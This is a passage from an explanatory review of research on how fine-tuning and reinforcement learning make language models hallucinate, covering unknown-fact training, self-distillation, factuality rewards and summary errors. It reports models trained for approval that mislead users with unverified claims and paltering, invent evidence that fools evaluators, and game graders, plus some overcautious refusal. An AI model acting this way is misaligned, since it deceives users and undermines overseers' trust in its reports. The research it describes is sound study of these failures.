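Learning to always name a year reduces the loss on every biography in the training set, while memorising one person's year helps only with that person. When the tuned model writes about someone else for whom it has learned only six details, it will tend to write ten. The user gets six correct details and four guesses, and each guess has a 1 in 50 chance of being right. If the labeller had given only the six details and added that the model had no information about the rest, the same training would have rewarded stopping there.

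### Sorting facts by what a model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how new facts in the training answers affect a model's use of facts it already had. They used PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, and short questions based on Wikidata. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. These 170 answers determined the category:

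| Category | Most likely answer | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | right with every prompt | not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | right with some prompts | not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | never right | sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share of unknown ones. The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on the test questions usually peaked after 5–10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the rest.

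The next table compares training sets drawn from a single category. The last two columns cover only test questions that were highly known before fine-tuning:

| Training questions | All test questions, at the peak | After 50 passes | Highly known questions, at the peak | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
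| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes over facts it did not know, the model failed on 44% of the questions it had previously answered correctly with every prompt. The best training set consisted of "maybe known" facts, which the model knew imperfectly. Training on them raised accuracy on other "maybe known" questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts, so fine-tuning can also teach a model to use its knowledge better.

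For the mixed training sets, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line relationship:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. In a set with equal numbers of each, learning all the unknown facts should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy on that set fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% at the end of training. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from training, though the effect was less than half as strong.

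Stopping training at the peak avoided most of the damage, as did removing the unknown questions. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". At the peak, the model trained this way answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers from 57% to 22%.

The study used one model and short questions, and 50 passes is far more than instruction tuning usually takes. It also does not establish why the errors occurred. The model may have learned to answer beyond its knowledge, or the new facts may have damaged its recall of old ones.

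### The habit of answering

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one training set, the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The tuned model then split most of its probability between B and C on unfamiliar test questions, but still favoured the correct letter on familiar ones. This is direct evidence that the model had learned which answers were typical for unfamiliar questions and used that pattern to make a "blind guess".

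The habit can also be useful. When Kang and colleagues labelled the unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, how often the model gave that reply no longer depended on familiarity.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the idea on long answers to real requests, using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They asked the pretrained model five questions about each claim and collected two answers to each question. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced an answer that agreed with it and no more than two produced one that contradicted it. By this test, about a fifth of the factual claims in an ordinary set of example answers were unknown to the model.

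Becker and colleagues then built three training sets with the same requests, the same 1,777 ordinary answers to edit and the same number of refusals (302). Only the share of known claims was meant to differ. They asked each tuned model for biographies of 500 people:

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies declined | Claims supported in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 52% |
| 50% | 13 | 40% |
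| 0% | 4 | 39% |

The three training sets contained the same number of refusals, but the models trained to state unknown facts almost never refused, which fits the habit explanation well. The sets also differed in answer length, from 16.5 claims per answer in the first to 12.6 in the last, but the last two models behaved almost identically despite a small difference in the length of their training answers. The first model scored better partly because it declined the hardest biographies.

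### Damage to old facts

A habit of guessing explains invented answers better than it explains why a model forgets facts it knew well. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied this forgetting in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 facts the model knew well and 8,000 it did not know. Its accuracy on other facts it had known well peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when the training set did not include the unknown facts.

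To find the cause, they taught the model invented places and their countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. After a million new facts, the name-like places reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the identifiers reduced it by at most 4.

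If the model had simply run out of storage, a million identifiers should have done about as much damage as a million names. A general habit of guessing should also have had a similar effect in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues instead attribute the forgetting to interference between similar names. They tested this with 10,000 facts of each kind, replacing pieces of some names with random characters. Similarity is the cosine between the model's internal representations of the new places and of real cities before fine-tuning, where 1 means the same direction:

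| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| All pieces from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

In this account, the network stores old and new facts in the same memory. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the representations of the two places. Many such changes can push "Greece" above "Italy". The risk grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old fact.

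This formula explains the order of the four rows but predicts the amount of forgetting poorly. Given the similarities above, a million identifiers would have at least 20 times the combined overlap of 10,000 name-like places, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative.

The experiment also doesn't rule out the habit as a cause of other errors, so both explanations can be true. Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, and Kang and colleagues found the habit mainly on questions the model could not answer.

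Fine-tuning may disturb recall in other ways. According to *PRISM* (2026), Ghosal and colleagues found that training on poorly stored facts can make a model give less weight to the particular subject and produce a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the right one. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

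### Self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting with self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format. They saved a frozen copy as the "teacher" and continued training the original on both known and unknown facts, with this loss:

total loss = loss on the training answers + difference from the teacher

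The second term compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token in the training examples. It lets the model learn a new answer but penalises other changes to its predictions. Limiting the comparison to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens worked about as well, while using 76 random tokens did not help. This suggests the method works by preserving the ranking of plausible answers, such as Italy over Greece.

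| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95% | 78% |
| Self-distillation | 93% | 91% |
| Changing only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |

Fine-tuning only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, taught the model the question format but almost no new facts. This is useful when a developer wants to change a model's behaviour without changing its knowledge. Self-distillation also helped two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, retain old facts. Their accuracy on those facts ended at about 95%, compared with 85–86% after ordinary fine-tuning.

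The benefit was less certain with realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. Accuracy on old facts fell from a peak of 86.9% to 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and ended at 85.2% with self-distillation. But the model had started at about 82%, so ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy by fewer than three points overall, or about six answers on a test of only 229 questions.

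### Learning style without knowledge

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of fine-tuning Llama 2 and other models. Full fine-tuning changes all the parameters, while LoRA trains only a small set of added ones. For each token in a tuned model's answer, they checked how likely the pretrained model was to write it.

LoRA mainly changed the openings of sentences and stylistic words such as "However" and "typically", leaving the rest close to what the pretrained model would have written. Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 326,000 made little difference to LoRA's results, which suggests that it taught the model a way of answering but few new facts. Full fine-tuning changed words throughout the answer, but GPT-4 rated the fully tuned models less factual than the LoRA models, even when the fully tuned models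 had 326 times as many training examples.

Many of the errors came from the training answers. When asked about the largest and shortest words in English, one fully tuned model reused wording from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Human evaluators traced 87% of 1,000 hallucinated phrases from fully tuned models to training examples about similar concepts, compared with 14% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. These judgements are evidence of reuse but can't prove where a phrase came from. LoRA is not a complete solution, since in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment accuracy on old facts after LoRA tuning was 81–83%, only slightly higher than after full fine-tuning.

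Imitating the style of training answers can cause a model to hallucinate even when it copies no facts from them. LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, contains many long expert answers. Models fine-tuned on it often began correctly and then invented details to reach a similar length. When Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the training answers, the resulting model's answers were more factual but less in-depth.

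### Truthfulness and helpfulness

In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) measured what a model loses when developers remove unfamiliar claims. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on long, human-written answers full of specialised facts. As they raised the share of this dataset from 10% to 100%, the proportion of true claims in the model's biographies fell from 57% to 50%. The drop appeared after only three passes through the data, so the problem doesn't require the very long training that Gekhman and colleagues used.

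They then removed the quarter of claims that the pretrained model was least certain about. Models trained on the remaining claims were more truthful but less helpful. Adding LIMA to the full dataset had the opposite effect, raising the helpfulness score from 16 to 26 and reducing the proportion of true claims in biographies from 50% to 47%. But GPT-4o, which judged helpfulness, was told to ignore whether answers were correct. Invented details could therefore raise the score, which exaggerates how much helpfulness is lost by removing them.

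Becker and colleagues' counts give a better idea of how much true information is lost. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with Wu and colleagues' removal method and with their own stricter test of what the model can recall. These results are again for 500 biographies, with unsupported claims calculated from the other figures:

| Training answers | Declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
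|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Without the least certain claims | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Only claims the model could recall | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

Removing the least certain claims eliminated about a third of the unsupported claims, with almost no loss of supported ones. The stricter method eliminated more than three quarters but halved the number of supported claims. It also made the model overcautious. On a test that mixed real and invented concepts, refusals rose from 44% to 66% for the invented ones and from about 12% to 27% for the real ones.

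Developers have adopted some of these ideas. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta matched Llama 3's tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that adding examples with attribution, hedging and refusals improved factuality without worsening other results, but gives no separate figures for the effect.

Wu and colleagues proposed keeping the full answers and training the model to list its uncertain claims at the end. If an example contained more than ten such claims, a general warning replaced the list. The answers remained about as helpful and truthful as before, but the warnings were only slightly better than chance. The share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged averaged 50–55%, compared with 50% for random flagging. A model could score 54.5%, for example, by flagging 30% of its false claims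 and 21% of its true ones. Even with the best possible cut-off, the uncertainty measure used to create the training examples would have scored only about 62%.

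## Training rewards for approval, for right answers and for supported claims

Reinforcement learning discourages an error only if the error lowers the reward. The reward may come from a human rater, a reward model, an answer key or an automatic fact-checker. If that grader fails to detect an unsupported claim, the claim gets the same reward as a true one.

Suppose that 100 claims in a model's answers include 10 plain errors, such as a wrong capital city, and 10 subtle unsupported claims, such as a plausible detail about an obscure person. The grader spots 90% of the plain errors and 20% of the subtle claims, and training removes everything the grader spots:

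| | Plain errors | Subtle unsupported claims | Total | Subtle share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| After training | 1 | 8 | 9 | 89% |
| After training, if the model replaces a third of the removed plain errors with subtle claims the grader misses | 1 | 11 | 12 | 92% |

Training removes more than half of the bad claims, but nearly all those that remain are hard to spot. If the model replaces some of the removed claims with more plausible inventions, subtle bad claims can become more common than before training. The same grader would now find no errors, because only the ones it misses are left.

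Graders also tend to reward detail. Suppose each claim earns 0.3 points for being informative and loses 1 point if the grader spots an error in it. If the grader spots 90% of plain errors and 20% of subtle unsupported claims, a plain error earns 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 points on average, and a subtle unsupported claim earns 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1. Training on this reward would teach a model to avoid plain errors and add subtle ones. Inventing details would lower the average score only if the grader spotted more than 30% of them.

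### A shopping assistant trained for satisfaction

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a reward for approval in a setting where the user could check almost nothing. An AI assistant helps someone choose between products. The assistant has a table of product features, while the user sees only the prices. The researchers controlled what the table showed about the feature the user wanted, then compared Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction:

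| What the table showed | Assistant claimed the product had the feature, before → after | Assistant expressed uncertainty, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |

The last row measures unsupported claims directly, because the assistant had no information about the feature. Before RLHF it usually admitted this, and afterwards it usually told the user what they hoped to hear.

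Liang and colleagues tested whether the model had become confused about the facts by using multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability the model assigned to each claim. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these probabilities and its statements to the user. The index is 0 when the correlation is perfect and 1 when there is none. RLHF raised it by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still tracked the facts but had become less committed to reporting them.

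They also had OpenAI's o3-mini label four kinds of misleading language. "Weasel words" are vague qualifiers such as "studies suggest", and "paltering" means using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. The table shows the reported increases after RLHF in the shopping scenarios, in a set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 other assistant roles, and on political questions:

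| | Shopping | Other assistant roles | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |

Meanwhile, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. In a regression on how well users' purchases turned out, the estimated harm from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 after RLHF, while the harm from unverified claims stayed about the same (0.58 before and 0.53 after). A check for false statements would miss paltering completely, because paltering misleads people with true statements.

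The shopping results probably exaggerate what RLHF does elsewhere, because the raters judged answers before receiving the product and could hardly check whether a claimed feature existed. The increases were much smaller in the other two settings. The RLHF models were also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The results for the four labels are less reliable than those for claims about features, because people who labelled the same texts barely agreed with each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03–0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). o3-mini matched the majority human label 70–90% of the time.

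### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can still recognise wrong answers after a model has been trained for approval. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one.

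For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One had learned from general preferences between chatbots, and the other from people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the simple tests that evaluators wrote themselves. Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, but approval did:

| | Increase in approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
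|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so differences in difficulty can't explain the change. Evaluators also didn't make less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

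Models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence they invented before it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, one model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The programs that models wrote also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

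### The missing story

The question-answering experiment had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and described the problem in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward models were never given the story that the questions were about. The model in training received only the first few hundred tokens, which were too few to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. It gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. With so little information, it could raise its reward only by sounding convincing.

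Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning but removed the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, that truncated text is common in training software. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because real raters don't have time to check a long document. However, the original paper did not mention these restrictions, and other researchers had cited the experiment as an example of ordinary RLHF going wrong.

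Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. Truncation affected about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there. Together, the two studies are good evidence that a grader without access to the source rewards persuasion and that a grader with access can reward accuracy, but they are weak evidence about how often commercial RLHF makes models more misleading.

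### Rewards for right answers

For mathematics and code, developers can replace a rater's opinion with an answer key or a set of tests. How persuasive an answer sounds then has no effect on its reward, but a grader that only marks answers right or wrong gives an honest "I don't know" the same score as a wrong guess.

The OpenAI (2025) system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, gives results on PersonQA, the company's test of facts about people. OpenAI's "hallucination rate" appears to be a share of all questions, which is the error rate as defined earlier, since it never adds up to more than 100% with accuracy. The last two columns follow from that reading:

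| | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than the earlier o1. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, but says the cause needs more research. It attributes the poor result of o4-mini, a smaller model, to its more limited knowledge. Comparing o3 with o1 can't show that reinforcement learning caused the guessing, because o1 was trained to reason in the same general way.

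*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training for reasoning. The benchmark has over 35,000 questions with no definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A model passes if it declines, asks for the missing information or points out the problem.

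Two reasoning models abstained on such questions 24% less, on average, than the instruction-tuned models they came from. The drop also occurred in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. While reasoning, the models often wrote that information was missing but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones without saying so in the answer.

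Both of those reasoning models were trained to imitate other models' reasoning, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward. Tülu 3, an open model with a published version from each stage of tuning, provides a better test. Its abstention generally improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but fell after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. On questions with missing context, abstention dropped sharply earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Model size made almost no difference to abstention among Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. The automatic judge of abstention was right on 88% of a hand-checked sample, so small differences between models mean little.

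### Adding problems without answers

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. One tuned Qwen model refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards.

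They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made by deleting or blurring a necessary condition, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Each cell shows the result of ordinary reinforcement learning and then the result with the unanswerable problems included:

| | Refused unanswerable word problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Right on school word problems | Right on competition problems |
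|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, pretrained | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, tuned | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, tuned | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models learned to refuse, but their accuracy fell by 2–5 points on school problems and 3–8 on competition problems. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in training to learn this. When half the training problems were unanswerable, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

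Shi and colleagues interpret the results on factual questions as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But every answerable question in the evaluation was mathematical. A model that refused all factual questions would also have scored 100% on them, so the results don't show whether the models could still answer ordinary factual questions. In a sample of the rewritten problems used for training, about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

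### How a penalty makes abstention worthwhile

*TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. It uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows how far each kind of answer is above or below the average in two invented groups of four (GRPO also rescales these differences):

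| Group | Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | 1 if right, otherwise 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 3 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | 1, 0 or −1 | none | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 right, 1 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | 1 if right, otherwise 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 right, 1 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | 1, 0 or −1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, "I don't know" can never score above the average, so training can make it rarer but not more common. With a penalty for errors, training encourages abstention on questions the model can't answer and discourages it on questions the model often gets right. In the experiment, the right-or-wrong reward quickly reduced abstention to nearly zero, while the three-level reward preserved it.

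A model could also exploit a reward for abstaining by refusing too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, therefore bases the reward on how often the model succeeds at each question. In simplified form, if the model succeeds 80% of the time, answering earns 0.8 on average and abstaining earns 0.2, with the values reversed if it succeeds 20% of the time. The method also reduces the reward for abstaining if the model begins to refuse too readily.

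*REIN* (2026) rewards abstention only when none of the sampled attempts is correct, and trains the model to review its reasoning before answering. Its proxy measure of hallucination fell by 58–72%, and accuracy on attempted questions rose by 6.6–14.2%. The models still attempted 86–91% of the questions on average, so they did not improve by refusing nearly everything.

### Did later models reverse the effect?

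Some later reasoning models guess much less, so training for reasoning doesn't have to make a model guess. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, and gpt-5-thinking made far fewer incorrect claims than o3. On the original *AA-Omniscience* questions, the hallucination rate of Google's models fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 15% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Not all newer models show this reversal. OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 still guessed on most of the *AA-Omniscience* questions it couldn't answer. The questions in these tests also all have answers, so the results don't show whether newer models have become better at noticing when a question lacks necessary information. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models were worse at this.

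### Early rewards for factual claims

Rewarding factuality requires a grader that checks an answer's claims. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled several answers to each request and scored them with *FActScore*. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They treated the more factual answer in each pair as the better one.

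The resulting 7-billion-parameter model had a 58% lower share of incorrect claims in biographies than Llama 2's ordinary chat version, and a 40% lower share in answers to medical questions. It also made more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones than the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone, so it had not improved just by writing less.

Tian and colleagues used the same kind of check for training and for the final score, so these results would not show any errors that the check consistently misses. They also tried a reward that did not use Wikipedia. They turned each claim into a question, asked a model that question 20 times and used the share of the most common answer as its confidence. This version came close to improving on both counts.

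Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that the better answer in a pair must also be one the model could have produced from its own knowledge. In a pilot with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they compared answers from the model alone with answers it wrote with access to retrieved documents:

| Model | Share of claims supported | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography |
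|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieved documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Trained to prefer its own more factual answers | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Trained to prefer answers written with documents over its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The answers written with access to documents were much more factual, but rewarding them increased incorrect claims by more than half. The model learned to imitate their detail without having the documents, much as supervised fine-tuning on facts it doesn't know can teach it to guess.

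The full method therefore uses the model's own answers as training examples for requests that need facts, and human-written answers for other requests, such as those for stories. It also adds separate pairs of answers ranked by factuality to the usual preference training, because ordinary rewards are often higher for longer, more detailed answers. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, *FActScore* was 5.6 points higher than with the standard procedure. An automatic judge preferred the new model's answers to the standard model's 51.2% of the time, so the gain in factuality apparently didn't make the answers less helpful.

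### Gaming a factuality reward

A model can easily raise its precision, the share of its claims that are true, by writing less. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pairs precision with recall, the share of relevant true facts that an answer includes. If ten facts belong in a biography, an answer that states only one of them has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. Nobody can list every relevant fact for every request, so the method rewards coverage of verified facts that the original model could state.

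*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model rewarded for detail can also raise its score with true but less relevant facts. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward meant to prevent this, which combines the share of claims that retrieved evidence supports, the number of supported claims, and a language model's rating of relevance.

A stricter alternative, used in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), is to retrieve documents for each answer and give 1 point if they support everything in it and 0 otherwise. The model can no longer make up for an error by adding minor correct claims, but longer answers are more likely to score 0. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims earns the point 77% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. To preserve useful answers, the method also penalises the model for drifting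 too far from its original behaviour.

A model can also reach a correct final answer through invented steps. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) therefore keeps the reward for the final answer and adds one for each sentence of the reasoning that the supplied evidence supports.

Checking against sources changes the incentives in the example at the start of this section. If the grader spots 80% of the subtle claims instead of 20%, each one earns 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 points, and training leaves 2 of the original 10. But VeriScore, an automatic checker that some of these rewards use, often disagrees with people about scientific claims. Paltering is even harder for automatic checkers to catch, because an answer can mislead by omission even if every claim in it is supported.

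## Summaries that say more than their source

When a model summarises a document, every fact it needs is in the prompt, so missing knowledge can't fully explain unsupported claims. The model may misread the document, fill a gap with a likely guess, or state a conclusion more broadly than the document does. InstructGPT made up information roughly half as often as GPT-3 when working from a source, and tuned models soon did even better on short news articles.

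### News summaries before and after tuning

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had people rate summaries from ten models. They used 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and 100 from the BBC, and three annotators judged whether each summary was faithful to its article. These are the average ratings for OpenAI's models when the prompt contained no example summaries:

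| | CNN and Daily Mail | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 29% | 26% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 29% | 77% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 76% | 80% |
| Tuned, 350 million | 88% | 81% |
| Tuned, 6.7 billion | 97% | 96% |
| Tuned, 175 billion | 99% | 97% |

The smallest tuned model did at least as well as an untuned model 500 times its size, although Zhang and colleagues had to infer the tuned models' sizes from their product names.

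Much of the gain from instruction tuning probably came from models understanding the request. The largest untuned model contradicted the article by writing that a £140,000 handbag was the most expensive in the world, then added an irrelevant question. Adding five example summaries to the prompt raised its faithfulness on the CNN and Daily Mail articles from 76% to 99%.

Unfaithful examples had the opposite effect. The standard reference summaries for the BBC articles are the articles' introductory sentences, and annotators rated only 37% of them faithful to the rest of the text. With five of these in the prompt, the largest tuned model's faithfulness fell from 97% to 77%. A few examples can therefore lead a model to add claims its source doesn't support, without any further training.

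Instruction tuning doesn't always help. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) found that most of the small models it compared performed about the same before and after tuning, and that the untuned versions often wrote summaries more consistent with the article. Newer pretrained models may already follow a simple request for a summary, so tuning would have less to improve.

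### Likely inferences from a conversation

News articles explain most of what readers need to know, but people in conversation leave out what they both already know. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) studied how models fill these gaps. They compared GPT-4 and Alpaca, a tuned model with 13 billion parameters, with older, smaller systems trained specifically to write summaries. Two professional fact-checkers marked every part of a summary that distorted the dialogue or had no evidence in it, and a linguist on the team sorted the errors.

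About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one such error. This was fewer than for any of the older systems, but far more than the under 5% reported for GPT-3's news summaries. Alpaca did worse overall than BART, the best of the older systems. The kinds of error had also changed:

| Kind of error | Example | GPT-4 and Alpaca | BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstantial inference | states a family relationship that the dialogue only suggests | 38% of errors | 1% |
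| Logical error | puts events in the wrong order or misses a negation | 17% | over 50% |
| Referential error | gives one speaker's words to the other | similar share | similar share |

The remaining categories included outside knowledge, such as adding "Joe" when a speaker said only "Biden", and jokes taken literally.

Inferences rose from 1% of errors in BART's summaries to 38% in those of the two newer models, too large a rise to be explained by a fall in other errors. If inferences had stayed as rare as in BART's summaries, other errors would have had to fall by about 98%, but over 30% of the newer models' summaries still contained an error. Referential errors also became harder to spot. BART's were mostly confused pronouns, while 58% of the newer models' referential errors attributed a statement or action to the wrong person, which can still read naturally.

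In one of the dialogues, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and tells her he has to work late. She asks about Johnny, and Greg asks her to pick him up. Betsy says she can't, because she is working long hours too and Tuesdays are Greg's days at the kindergarten. The first sentence below is invented for comparison, and the other two restate parts of GPT-4's summary:

| Sentence | Evidence in the dialogue | Result |
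|---|---|---|
| Betsy agrees to pick Johnny up. | She says she can't. | contradicted |
| Johnny is Greg and Betsy's son. | They share the kindergarten run, but neither says whose child he is. | inferred |
| Greg has to work late. | He says so. | supported |

Most readers would make the same inference about Johnny, and it is probably right. Other inferences have less support. In another dialogue, Cameron calls Peyton "honey" and says there isn't time to come home with a video game. The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter, but "honey" doesn't establish that, since Greg also uses it for Betsy, who is evidently his partner.

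### Conclusions broader than the study

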